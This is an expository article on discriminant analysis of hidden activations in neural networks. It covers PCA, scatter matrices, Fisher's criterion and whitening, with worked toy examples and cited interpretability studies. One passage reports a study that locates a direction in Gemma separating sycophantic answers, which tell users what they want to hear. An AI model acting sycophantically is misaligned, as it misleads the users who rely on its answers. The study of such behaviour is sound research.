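# Discriminant analysis of hidden activations: finding the subspaces that separate a network's output classes

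## Hidden activations, output classes and why labels are needed

Discriminant analysis of hidden activations is a statistical method for studying how a neural network works internally. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers its internal units produce, and sorts these records into classes, usually by the answer the network gave. The researcher then computes the few directions along which the classes differ most relative to the spread inside each class. Discriminant analysis dates from the 1930s. Psychologists and computer scientists first applied it to small networks in the early 1990s, and researchers now apply it to models of language, speech and images.

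### From an input to a point

A neural network consists of layers of units. The input layer holds the input as numbers, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden because neither the designer nor the training data specifies what their units should produce. Each unit after the input layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs, and the hidden units take on whatever values help produce those outputs.

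For each input, a hidden layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called the *hidden activation* for that input. If the layer has two units, the list is a pair of numbers that can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. If it has 300 units, the list is a point in a 300-dimensional space, where distances, angles and averages work just as they do on paper. This space is called activation space, and a thousand inputs make a cloud of a thousand points in it.

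A toy network with two hidden units sorts its inputs into two classes, A and B. The table shows the activations for eight inputs, four short and four long. Length is unrelated to class, since each class contains two short inputs and two long ones.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Network's answer | First principal component | 2 × unit 2 − unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0 | 0 | A | 0.0 | 0 |
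| short | 0 | 2 | A | 1.5 | 4 |
| long | 4 | 2 | A | 4.2 | 0 |
| long | 4 | 4 | A | 5.7 | 4 |
| short | 0 | 3 | B | 2.2 | 6 |
| short | 0 | 5 | B | 3.6 | 10 |
| long | 4 | 5 | B | 6.4 | 6 |
| long | 4 | 7 | B | 7.8 | 10 |

The last two columns are projections. A direction in activation space is itself a list of numbers, w, with one entry per unit, and to project an activation h onto w is to multiply the entries pairwise and add:

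z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … 

The result is a single number that gives the point's position along that direction. It is in ordinary units of distance if the squares of the entries of w add up to 1, and in rescaled units otherwise. The final column uses w = (−1, 2). A unit in the next layer performs the same operation before it applies its curve, which is one reason it is natural to look for directions in a network.

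Two directions span a plane, three span an ordinary three-dimensional space, and the general term for the space spanned by any number of directions is *subspace*. Projecting a cloud of points onto a subspace keeps their positions along the chosen directions and discards the rest, much as a shadow on a wall keeps height and width but loses depth. The choice of subspace determines which differences between the points remain.

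### The directions of greatest variance

One obvious place to put the lamp is where the shadow comes out largest. *Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how far numbers spread. In the toy network unit 1 has mean 2 and variance 4, and unit 2 has mean 3.5 and variance 4.25. The units also tend to rise together, and *covariance* measures that: for each input, multiply the deviation of one unit from its mean by the deviation of the other, then average the products. Here the covariance is 2. With the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, these numbers form the covariance matrix C, whose rows in this case are (4, 2) and (2, 4.25). For any direction w of length one, the variance of the projections is

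4w₁² + 2 · 2w₁w₂ + 4.25w₂²,

so C contains the spread of the cloud in every direction, not merely along the two axes.

The direction of greatest variance is an *eigenvector* of the covariance matrix C. Multiplying a direction by a matrix generally changes where it points, but an eigenvector v is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that Cv = λv. The factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the cloud along it. For the eight points, v = (0.685, 0.729) is an eigenvector, because multiplying it by C gives (4.20, 4.47), which is 6.13 times v. The other eigenvector, (−0.729, 0.685), has eigenvalue 2.12, so the variance is greatest along the first.

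Principal component analysis (PCA) computes these eigenvectors and ranks them by eigenvalue. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the next is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and the researcher keeps as many as seem useful. In the toy network, the first component accounts for 6.13 of the total variance of 8.25, or 74%. Reducing each point in the cloud to a single number along any other direction would preserve less of the variance.

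The first component is still a poor guide to the output class. In order of that component, the classes in the table are A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, so no single cut along it classifies more than six of the eight inputs correctly. A cut along the second component classifies seven correctly, yet a researcher who settled for the first component's 74% of the variance would have discarded the second. The combination in the final column separates all eight, with values of 0 or 4 for every A and 6 or 10 for every B. The first component perfectly separates short inputs, which all fall below 4, from long ones, which all fall above it. PCA picks up length because it causes much of the spread in this layer, even though it has nothing to do with whether an input is A or B.

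This is possible in any network, because a hidden unit's variance does not determine its influence on the output. A unit can vary widely across inputs and barely change the output if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Another may vary little but affect the output more because its outgoing weights are large. PCA uses only the activations, not the weights that come after them.

This problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria applied PCA to a network with 300 hidden units that converts spelling into speech sounds. When he plotted the average position for each pairing of letter and sound, two components were enough to separate vowels, consonants and silent letters. But when he plotted individual words, exception words such as "give" fell in the wrong cluster, even though the network pronounced them correctly.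 The first three components held only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, about 24% in all, and shrinking the hidden layer to 30 units raised that to no more than 38%. A plot of two or three components may therefore omit most of the variance, and the variance it keeps may not be the part that matters. Adding components would fix only the first of these problems.

PCA is the right method for a researcher who does not yet know what to look for. But it can find the difference between A and B only by luck, because the calculation does not use the class labels. Swapping the labels of any two points in the table would leave every number in the PCA unchanged. To reliably find the directions in which classes differ, the analyst has to supply the labels.

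### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of labels is the network's own output. The analyst groups the activations by the class the network output, even when it was wrong, and the analysis then shows how the hidden layer differs between those classes. In the last layer before the output, some separation is built in, because the output weights draw flat boundaries between the classes. The analysis can still show how the classes are arranged, which are neighbours, and which inputs are close to a boundary. In earlier layers, the classes may not be separated at all.

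Labels can also come from the correct answer, which the analyst knows from the training data or from some other authority. The question is then whether the layer contains what the network would need in order to be right. For a network that makes no mistakes the two labellings coincide, as they did for Bullinaria's network on the words in its training set. They part company on errors, and there the comparison is useful. Suppose that the long input with activation (4, 4) in the table, to which the toy network answered A, was really a B. Regroup the points by correct answer and unit 2 alone separates them: the three true As have values of 0, 2 and 2, and the five true Bs have values of 3 or more. The hidden layer had kept the classes apart, and the mistake came from the way the output layer weighed the two units. Had the point been lost among the As in every direction, the fault would have lain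 further back. (Eight points prove little, of course, and a real analysis would need many more errors than one.)

Finally, the analyst may choose a category other than the network's answer or the correct one, such as input length. This shows whether a layer distinguishes inputs by that property, whether or not the task requires it. Wiles and Ollila, in *Intersecting regions*, grouped the hidden activations of a small network by the number of objects in a scene. They were surprised to find separate regions for zero, one and two objects, although the output units only had to represent individual features such as "square" or "circle".

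A layer can separate two kinds of input even if the rest of the network never uses the difference. In the toy network, unit 1 separates short inputs from long ones perfectly, but the network answers A no more often for short inputs than for long ones. Labels chosen by the analyst therefore give no evidence that the network uses the difference they mark. Labels taken from the network's answers tie the directions to its behaviour, though only by correlation. For that reason, "output class" in this report means a class of inputs to which the network gave the same answer, unless noted otherwise.

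### Origin of the method

The idea of looking for a direction that separates known groups comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) used Edgar Anderson's measurements of the length and width of sepals and petals on fifty plants from each of three species of iris. He looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that would make the difference between the species means as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within species. The same calculation applies to a network, with the activations of hidden units in place of the flower measurements and output classes in place of species.

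Fisher's method handled only two groups, but he had three species of iris. Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher’s Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* that Fisher got round this with a hypothesis from genetics, which predicted that the average *Iris versicolor* would lie between the other two species, twice as far from *setosa* as from *virginica*. The hypothesis fixed in advance how to compare the three means, so he had only one direction to find. This approach depended on prior knowledge of irises, but it worked very well. In Mardia's recalculation, it puts only two of the 150 flowers in the wrong species, the same number as the later method for several groups.

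Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, sketched an extension of discriminant analysis to any number of groups, in which s groups yield s − 1 directions that together define a "general discriminant space". Mardia calls that treatment somewhat incomplete, and Fisher finished it in papers of 1939 and 1940. Credit for the many-group method nevertheless usually goes to C. R. Rao, one of Fisher's doctoral students, for a 1948 paper on biological classification. Statisticians call the resulting directions canonical variates, so the method came to be called *canonical discriminant analysis* (CDA), and it was applied to neural networks under that name.

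Canonical discriminant analysis (CDA) reached neural network research around 1991, when researchers already had two ways of studying hidden activations. Jeffrey Elman had trained networks on simple sentences and applied hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins nearby points into groups and then joins those groups into larger ones. The words grouped into nouns and verbs, though nobody had given the network those categories. He also used PCA to show the main dimensions of variation. Neither method needs labels, and both suit a researcher who wants to discover what groups exist. Janet Wiles and Anthony Bloesch, by contrast, already knew which logical states their network had to track, so they labelled each activation with its state and used CDA to view the clusters.

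Their procedure, like every later version of it, has three steps. The analyst splits the variation of the activations into within-class and between-class parts, chooses the directions along which the between-class variation is largest relative to the within-class variation, and interprets those directions.

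## Splitting the variation of activations within and between classes

Two activations can differ because the network assigned their inputs to different classes, or for other reasons. The first step of discriminant analysis separates these differences by comparing each activation with the average of its class. Fisher had used the same split since the 1920s in the analysis of variance, for instance to compare crop yields from plots given different fertilisers, but he applied it to one measurement at a time. Discriminant analysis applies it to all the hidden units at once and also measures how they vary together.

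### The three scatter matrices

Suppose we have n activations in G classes, with n_g of them in class g. The class mean m_g is the average of the activations in class g, unit by unit, and the overall mean m is the average of all n. If the classes differ in size, m is weighted toward the means of the larger ones.

The table shows eight activations from another toy network, again with two hidden units and two answers. Its units can take negative values.

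| Network's answer | Activation | Offset from class mean | Offset of class mean from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |
| A | (−1, −3) | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) |
| A | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (−2, 0) |
| B | (−5, −3) | (−3, −3) | (−2, 0) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| B | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |

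The mean of class A is (2, 0), the mean of class B is (−2, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0).

To measure spread, the analyst takes an offset d = (a, b) and multiplies its entries together in every combination. The result is a small matrix with rows (a², ab) and (ab, b²), called the outer product and written ddᵀ. Adding up the outer products for many activations gives a *scatter matrix*. Discriminant analysis uses three of them, for within-class, between-class and total scatter:

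S_W = Σ_g Σ_{i in g} (h_i − m_g)(h_i − m_g)ᵀ

S_B = Σ_g n_g (m_g − m)(m_g − m)ᵀ

S_T = Σ_i (h_i − m)(h_i − m)ᵀ

In the example, the offsets of unit 1 from the class mean are 3, −3, 1 and −1 in both classes. Their squares sum to 20 per class and 40 in all, as do those for unit 2. The products of the two units' offsets are 9, 9, −1 and −1, which sum to 16 per class and 32 in all. For S_B, each of the eight activations contributes 4 on unit 1, the square of 2 or −2, and 0 on unit 2.

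| | Unit 1 (squares) | Unit 2 (squares) | Unit 1 × unit 2 (off the diagonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_W | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| S_B | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| S_T | 72 | 40 | 32 |

Unit 2 has the same average in both classes, so an analyst who inspected the units one at a time would discard it. But within each class, its correlation with unit 1 is 32/40 = 0.8. When unit 2 is high, unit 1 is probably high too in either class, and the analyst can correct for this before judging the class from unit 1. The best direction for separating these points therefore uses both units.

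### Why the two parts add up to the total

In every column of the table, S_W and S_B add up to S_T. This holds for any activations and any labels. The proof starts by going from the overall mean to an activation by way of its class mean:

h_i − m = (h_i − m_g) + (m_g − m)

Taking the outer product of each side with itself gives

(h_i − m)(h_i − m)ᵀ = (h_i − m_g)(h_i − m_g)ᵀ + (m_g − m)(m_g − m)ᵀ + (h_i − m_g)(m_g − m)ᵀ + (m_g − m)(h_i − m_g)ᵀ

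Now add this up over all the inputs. The left side becomes S_T. On the right, the first term becomes S_W, and the next becomes S_B, because it occurs once for each of the n_g members of class g. That leaves the two cross terms. Within a class, m_g − m is the same for every input, so it comes out of the sum:

Σ_{i in g} (h_i − m_g)(m_g − m)ᵀ = [Σ_{i in g} (h_i − m_g)] (m_g − m)ᵀ = 0

The bracket is zero because offsets from an average always cancel. The other cross term is the transpose of this one, so it is also zero.

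The cross terms do not vanish for a single activation. On unit 1, the activation (5, 3) has a squared offset of 25 from the overall mean, but the squared within-class and between-class offsets add up to only 3² + 2² = 13. The remaining 12 is the cross term, 2 × 3 × 2. For (−1, −3), the squared offset is 1, the two parts again add up to 13, and the cross term is −12. The other two members of class A have cross terms of 4 and −4, so the cross terms for the class sum to zero.

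Nothing in the proof depends on how the activations are distributed, and the identity also holds along any direction w:

wᵀS_T w = wᵀS_W w + wᵀS_B w

The *separation ratio* is the between-class part divided by the total. It ranges from 0, when the class means coincide along w, to 1, when there is no spread within the classes. It is 32/72 = 0.44 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2.

### Class sizes and the limit on dimensions

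Scatter is a sum, so it grows with the number of recorded inputs, whereas covariance is an average. Dividing S_W by n = 8 gives a within-class covariance with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Statisticians usually divide by n − G instead, which is 6 here, to estimate the covariance for inputs in general, because offsets from a mean computed on the same data are slightly too small.

Sources differ in how they name and scale these matrices. Bullinaria calls the undivided sums covariances. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, divide S_T by n but not S_W, so the two parts add up to S_T only without that division, which they say can be dropped. Dividing all the matrices by the same number does not change the separation ratio.

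The weighting of the classes matters more. S_B as defined above weights each class by its size. Ghojogh and colleagues also give a version that leaves out n_g, so that every class counts equally. In the example, this reduces the entry for unit 1 from 32 to 8, so the within-class and between-class entries add up to 48 instead of the total, 72. Weighting by size preserves the sum but makes rare answers count for little. For two classes whose means are a distance d apart, the between-class scatter is d² × n₁n₂/n. With d = 4, this is 32 for two classes of four but only 14 for classes of seven and one. Recording the same number of inputs for each answer makes the classes count equally and preserves the sum.

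With either weighting, S_B has a limited *rank*, meaning the number of independent directions in which a matrix registers any spread. Two means lie on a line and three lie in a plane, and in general G means span at most G − 1 dimensions. Suárez-Díaz, García and Herrera (2020), in *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning*, prove this from the fact that the offsets of the class means, weighted by class size, cancel:

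n₁(m₁ − m) + n₂(m₂ − m) + … + n_G(m_G − m) = 0

Any one offset is therefore determined by the others. Since S_B is built only from these G offsets, its rank is at most G − 1. The rank can be lower, for instance when three means lie on one line.

Adding hidden units does not raise this limit. Bullinaria's reading network has 300 hidden units and 38 possible speech sounds in its output, so if each sound is a class, the class means differ in at most 37 dimensions and coincide in the other 263. When a network has more classes than units, the class means can differ in every dimension, so a language model that chooses among 50,000 words using a layer of 4,000 units has a limit of 4,000.

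S_W usually fills many more dimensions, because each activation can add a new one. Its rank is at most n − G, since one offset in each class can be computed from the others. For 160 activations in two classes from a layer of 300 units, at least 142 independent directions have no within-class scatter. More data would almost certainly reveal some scatter in those directions.

### What varies inside a class

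S_W includes all the variation in activations among inputs that share an answer. In Bullinaria's network, the class of inputs pronounced with a short "i" includes both "tint" and "give", so S_W contains the effects of all the surrounding letters. In a language model, the inputs that lead to one answer may differ in their words, topic, length and style. Variation that looks like noise mostly comes from differences between inputs that the analyst has not identified, since a trained network normally produces the same activation each time it gets the same input.

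Position in the text is one such difference. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer produces a separate activation for every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) isolates the effect of position by subtracting means, much as discriminant analysis does for classes. The offset for position ten is the average activation at that position across many texts, minus the overall mean. The offset for a text is the average over all its positions, minus the same overall mean. The residual is what remains of an activation after subtracting the overall mean and both offsets. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) also uses averages to divide activations into a positional part and a semantic part. If an analyst groups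 activations by answer but records them at many positions, S_W will therefore include positional offsets, which recording at one fixed position would remove.

Such effects stay entirely within S_W only if they are balanced across the classes. If one answer mostly follows long inputs, the average effect of length shifts the mean of that class and so contributes to S_B. S_B therefore mixes differences in the answer with differences in anything that regularly accompanies it.

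Small transformers trained on artificial data show more exactly what the two parts contain. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, generated sequences of rolls from biased dice. Each sequence came from one die, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was. They averaged the activations for each combination of die and latest roll, and treated the remainder as a residual. According to their theory, once the sequence is long enough for the network to have identified the die, the residual shrinks towards zero and each activation is close to a sum:

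activation ≈ overall mean + offset for the die + offset for the latest roll

If the analyst labels the activations by die, the offset for the die goes into S_B and the variation due to the latest roll goes into S_W. The roll variation encodes information about the network's input, and an analyst interested in rolls would want it in S_B.

This description requires the latest roll to have the same effect whichever die produced it, which statisticians call the absence of an interaction. Yan and colleagues also report that the description breaks down for sequences with a string of balanced brackets scattered through them. The next symbol in these sequences depends on the whole history of brackets, which no short stretch of recent symbols can summarise. Much of the variation therefore remains in the residual, and so in S_W, even after the analyst sorts the activations by both task and symbol.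 The balance between the two parts also changes with depth and during training.

### Regrouping the same activations

Since S_T does not depend on the labels, relabelling the activations only moves scatter between S_W and S_B. Suppose that the four activations in the example with a positive value on unit 2 came from questions and the other four from statements. The means of these new classes are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the matrices become:

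| | Unit 1 (squares) | Unit 2 (squares) | Unit 1 × unit 2 (off the diagonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_W | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| S_B | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| S_T | 72 | 40 | 32 |

The separation ratio of unit 2 rises from 0 to 0.8, while that of unit 1 falls from 0.44 to 0.11. The between-class sum of squares over both units is now 40 out of 112, compared with 32 when the labels were the network's own answers. The network has not changed, but the split depends on the labels as well as the activations. A large S_B shows only that the labels line up with some of the spread.

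The split also depends on the number of classes. Dividing a class into smaller ones can only move scatter from S_W to S_B, and merging classes can only move it back. If every activation had its own class, S_W would be zero and the separation would look perfect. Even randomly assigned labels put, on average, a fraction (G − 1)/(n − 1) of the total scatter between the classes. For two classes of four activations each, that is one seventh, or 16 out of 112, so the 32 for the network's answers is only twice the average for random labels.

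This fraction quickly becomes tiny with more data, but it is an average over all directions, and discriminant analysis picks the direction with the highest ratio. Bullinaria took 511 activations from his network, 239 for the long "i" of "pint" and 272 for the short "i", and found a direction with a separation ratio of 0.98. He also assigned the same activations to two groups at random. The average fraction would have been about 0.2%, but the best direction reached a ratio of 0.61.

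The split does not preserve differences in spread between classes, as another regrouping of the eight points shows. Suppose that the activations with 3 or −3 on unit 2 came from English inputs, and those with 1 or −1 from French ones. Both classes now have their mean at (0, 0), so S_B is zero and every direction has a separation ratio of 0. Yet unit 2 is enough to identify the language every time, because its activation is more than 2 away from zero for every English input and no French one. S_W loses this difference because it adds the scatters of the two classes together. On unit 2, the English inputs contribute 36 and the French ones 4, but S_W contains only the total of 40. In the original grouping by answer, the two classes had identical scatter, so there was no difference in spread to lose.

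The English class also consists of two clumps, one containing (5, 3) and (1, 3) and the other (−1, −3) and (−5, −3). Its mean falls in the empty space between them, so the gap adds to S_W as if it were ordinary spread. Ghojogh and colleagues trace this weakness to discriminant analysis's assumption that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. The identity S_T = S_W + S_B holds without this assumption, but the class means and a shared S_W fully describe the classes only if each class is such a cloud and all the clouds have the same shape and size.

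## Choosing the directions that best separate the classes

A good direction w makes the between-class scatter wᵀS_B w large and the within-class scatter wᵀS_W w small. Often no direction does both, because the class means may be furthest apart along a direction in which every class is also widely spread. The analyst therefore needs a rule for balancing the two.

### Fisher's criterion

Fisher's rule is to maximise the ratio

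J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

Ghojogh and colleagues also describe a rule that subtracts α times the within-class scatter from the between-class scatter, but the analyst has to choose α. The ratio has no such parameter, and it doesn't depend on the length of w, since doubling w multiplies both scatters by four.

Because length does not matter, we can fix it so that wᵀS_W w = 1 and then maximise wᵀS_B w alone. The standard tool for a maximum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, here λ:

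L = wᵀS_B w − λ(wᵀS_W w − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to w, which is 2S_B w − 2λS_W w, must be zero. This gives

S_B w = λ S_W w

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, whose solutions are the directions w for which S_B w equals λ times S_W w. Multiplying both sides on the left by wᵀ shows that λ equals J(w), so the best direction is the solution with the largest λ. If S_W has an inverse, the problem becomes S_W⁻¹S_B w = λw, which any standard eigenvalue routine can solve.

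For two classes no such routine is necessary. Write d for the mean difference m₁ − m₂. Then S_B = (n₁n₂/n) ddᵀ, and

S_B w = (n₁n₂/n) d (dᵀw)

The last bracket is a single number, so S_B w is a multiple of d whatever w is. S_W w must then be a multiple of d too, which means that

w ∝ S_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

In the example with eight activations, S_W has rows (40, 32) and (32, 40). Its inverse is 1/72 times the matrix with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). The mean difference is (4, 0), so w is proportional to (5, −4). As a check, S_B w = (160, 0) and S_W w = (72, 0), so S_B w = λ S_W w with λ = 160/72 ≈ 2.22.

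| Direction | Scores of class A | Scores of class B | λ or J | Separation ratio | Correct with the best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant direction (5, −4) | 1, 7, 13, 19 | −19, −13, −7, −1 | 2.22 | 0.69 | 8 of 8 |
| Mean difference (1, 0) | −1, 1, 3, 5 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 6 of 8 |
| First principal component (0.85, 0.53) | −2.4, 1.4, 2.0, 5.8 | −5.8, −2.0, −1.4, 2.4 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6 of 8 |

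Only the discriminant direction fully separates the classes. It gives unit 2 a weight almost as large as unit 1's because subtracting unit 2 cancels much of the spread in unit 1 that is unrelated to the class.

A short piece of algebra links λ to the separation ratio. Adding λS_B w to both sides of the eigenvalue problem gives (1 + λ)S_B w = λS_T w, or

S_B w = [λ/(1 + λ)] S_T w

Replacing S_W with S_T in the denominator therefore gives the same directions in the same order, with eigenvalues λ/(1 + λ), which are the separation ratios. For the eight activations, the ratio is 2.22/3.22 = 0.69. Bullinaria's ratio of 0.98 for two vowels corresponds to a λ of about 49, and his ratio of 0.61 for a random grouping corresponds to a λ of about 1.6. *Quantized Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) puts S_T in the numerator instead, which adds 1 to J and doesn't change the directions.

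The discriminant direction may hold very little of the variance. In the example, it holds 25% of the total scatter, while the first principal component holds 82%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a far larger gap in Google's language model Gemma. The discriminant direction cleanly separated sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, from other answers, but held only 0.1% of the variance. With that direction removed, the first principal component held 46.6%.

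The paper concludes that sycophancy lies along a very low-variance direction, but this result is partly due to the criterion. Multiplying by S_W⁻¹ shrinks the mean difference along directions where the classes are widely spread, so w tends towards low-variance directions. In the eight-point example, the mean difference lies along unit 1, which holds 64% of the scatter. The class means can therefore also differ along high-variance directions when the discriminant direction has low variance.

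### The same calculation by whitening

The eigenvalue problem is easier to picture as a change of scale followed by PCA:

1. *Whiten the activations.* Find the eigenvectors of S_W, express each activation in coordinates along them, and divide each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. The within-class scatter is now 1 in every direction.
2. *Apply PCA to the class means.* Compute the whitened class means, count each one as many times as its class has activations, and find their principal directions. The eigenvalues of this PCA are the λs.
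3. *Map the directions back.* Divide the coordinates of each principal direction by the same square roots, then convert them into weights on the original units.

After whitening, the denominator of J is the same for every direction of length one. Only the scatter of the class means is left to maximise, and PCA does that. In symbols, let S_W^(−1/2) stand for the whitening and substitute w = S_W^(−1/2)u:

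J = uᵀMu / uᵀu, where M = S_W^(−1/2) S_B S_W^(−1/2)

M is symmetric, and its top eigenvector maximises the fraction. Step 3 divides again, rather than multiplying to undo the earlier division, because w has to act on raw activations. Projecting a whitened activation onto u gives uᵀS_W^(−1/2)h, which is the projection of the raw activation h onto S_W^(−1/2)u.

For the eight activations, S_W has eigenvalue 72 along (1, 1) and 8 along (1, −1). The mean difference (4, 0) has a coordinate of 2.83 along each. Whitening divides these coordinates by √72 and √8, giving 1/3 and 1. With only two classes, this whitened mean difference is also the principal direction. Dividing by the square roots again puts the coordinates in the ratio 1 to 9, so the discriminant direction is 1 × (1, 1) + 9 × (1, −1) = (10, −8), which is twice (5, −4). It has more of (1, −1) because the classes are narrow along that direction.

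The shape of S_W can matter as much as the distance between the means. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, derives lower and upper bounds on the largest λ that differ by a factor of G − 1 times the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S_W. In the eight-point example, that factor is 9: dividing the total between-class scatter of 32 by 72 and by 8 gives bounds of 0.44 and 4, and the true value is 2.22. In a layer with thousands of units, where activations vary far more along some directions than others, the distance between the means alone gives only a very rough idea of λ.

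The paper also describes an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, whose number representations had clear periodic patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes trained to read a number's remainder from these representations still did no better than chance.

Whitening fails if S_W has an eigenvalue of zero, which always happens when there are fewer activations than units. *GO-LDA* (Liu, Cai and Niranjan, 2023) describes the usual fix, a simple form of shrinkage that adds a small number, such as 0.005, to each diagonal entry of S_W.

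### Several directions at once

With more than two classes, one direction may separate A from B while another separates both from C. The eigenvalue problem supplies up to G − 1 directions with λ above zero, because S_B has no higher rank. To judge k directions together, make them the columns of a matrix V. The projected activations then have a between-class scatter matrix VᵀS_B V and a within-class scatter matrix VᵀS_W V, each with k rows and columns. A criterion has to turn these matrices into a single number, and two are common:

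trace criterion: tr[(VᵀS_W V)⁻¹ VᵀS_B V]

determinant criterion: det(VᵀS_B V) / det(VᵀS_W V)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant of a scatter matrix measures the squared volume that the cloud fills. For k up to the rank of S_B, the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues maximise both criteria, giving the sum of their λs for the trace and the product for the determinant. Neither value changes if we replace the columns of V with other directions that span the same space, so the criteria determine a subspace but not the axes within it.

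What fixes the axes is a further condition. In the formulation by Ferrandi, Kravchenko and colleagues (2022), in *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis*, each new direction maximises J among the directions whose scores are uncorrelated with all the earlier scores inside the classes:

wᵢᵀS_W wⱼ = 0

This condition makes the directions perpendicular in the whitened space, but mapping them back generally changes the angles. The eight activations show by how much. Since S_W(5, −4) is (72, 0), the direction whose scores are uncorrelated with those along (5, −4) is (0, 1), or unit 2 alone. The lines through (5, −4) and (0, 1) meet at an angle of about 51 degrees. (With only two classes, (0, 1) has an eigenvalue of zero and would not appear among the results.)

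Liu and his co-authors prove the general point by noting that S_W⁻¹S_B is usually not symmetric, and they say that decades of literature overlooked it. This second claim is doubtful, because uncorrelated scores are part of the standard definition. They also object that only the first direction maximises J. This is true if the later directions are unconstrained, but each of them maximises J under the condition above. Uncorrelated scores are preferable when the aim is to avoid counting the same within-class variation twice, and perpendicular directions are preferable when a plot should be faithful to distances in activation space.

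Each direction's eigenvalue λ is the value of J along it, so the eigenvalues rank the directions. Software often reports each λ as a share of the sum. Eigenvalues of 6 and 2 give shares of 75% and 25%, but so do 0.06 and 0.02, where the classes overlap almost completely in every direction. The shares help in deciding how many directions to plot, but judging the separation requires the eigenvalues themselves.

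Another criterion, the trace ratio, is tr(VᵀS_B V)/tr(VᵀS_W V), where the columns of V are orthogonal unit vectors. *Nested subspace learning with flags* (2025) points out that only the trace criterion above has an explicit solution through generalised eigenvectors. The trace ratio requires an iterative search, but it can return more than G − 1 directions. Ferrandi et al. compared the two methods on real datasets and found that Fisher's did as well or better on many of them.

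The trace ratio can also mislead when the layer is wide. *A Harmonic Mean Linear Discriminant Analysis for Robust Image Classification* (2016) shows that, with S_T in the denominator, the best subspace has no within-class scatter whenever enough directions without it exist. With 160 activation vectors from a 300-unit layer and two classes, there are at least 142 such directions, and the criterion reaches its maximum of 1 even if the separation would vanish with more data.

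### When other methods give the same direction

The simplest alternative is the mean difference d, which researchers often use as a direction in language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it matches the discriminant direction when the class covariances are equal and spherical, meaning that each class has the same spread in every direction. Multiplying by S_W⁻¹ then only rescales d. The two directions also match under the weaker condition that d is an eigenvector of S_W. They differ in the eight-point example because S_W(4, 0) is (160, 128), which is not a multiple of (4, 0).

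Least-squares regression gives the discriminant direction for any two classes. Code A as 1 and B as −1, and fit a weighted sum of the units, plus a constant, to these labels. The weights b that minimise the squared error satisfy

S_T b = Σ_i (h_i − m)y_i = (2n₁n₂/n) d

so b is proportional to S_T⁻¹d. This is the same direction as S_W⁻¹d, because swapping S_W for S_T does not change the solution of the eigenvalue problem. For the eight activations b is (10/29, −8/29), again a multiple of (5, −4). The share of label variance that the regression explains, its R², is 0.69, the separation ratio.

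With three or more classes, the regression can be extended by giving each class its own column of labels, with 1 for members and 0 for all other examples, and fitting all the columns at once. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) notes that this is not equivalent to discriminant analysis. The regression weights span the discriminant subspace, but the individual columns of weights are not the discriminant directions. Optimal scoring also chooses the numerical score that each class receives, and its directions match those of discriminant analysis up to scaling.

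Analysts can use regression techniques to find discriminant directions. *A New Regression Lens on Multi-Class Classification* (2024) derives a formula that connects the regression coefficients to these directions, and applies it to penalised regressions, including one that sets many coefficients to zero. For a hidden layer, this kind of penalty could give a direction that depends on a few dozen units instead of thousands.

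The third equivalence explains why the criterion is a sensible one for classification, although Fisher's ratio makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Suppose that each class is a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, and that all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The log probability density of an activation h in class g is then a constant minus

½(h − m_g)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m_g)

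When we subtract the expression for one class from that for another, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancels. This leaves the projection of h onto the discriminant direction, hᵀΣ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), plus a constant. A threshold on this projection, adjusted for how common each class is, therefore makes the fewest errors of any classifier, including those with curved boundaries.

For more than two classes, Ferrandi and colleagues show that the best rule projects h onto all the discriminant directions, scaled to equal within-class spread, and chooses the class with the nearest projected mean, again adjusting for class frequency. Dropping the weaker directions corresponds to a Gaussian model whose class means must lie in a lower-dimensional space. The nearest-mean rule still works without the Gaussian assumption, but it may not be the best.

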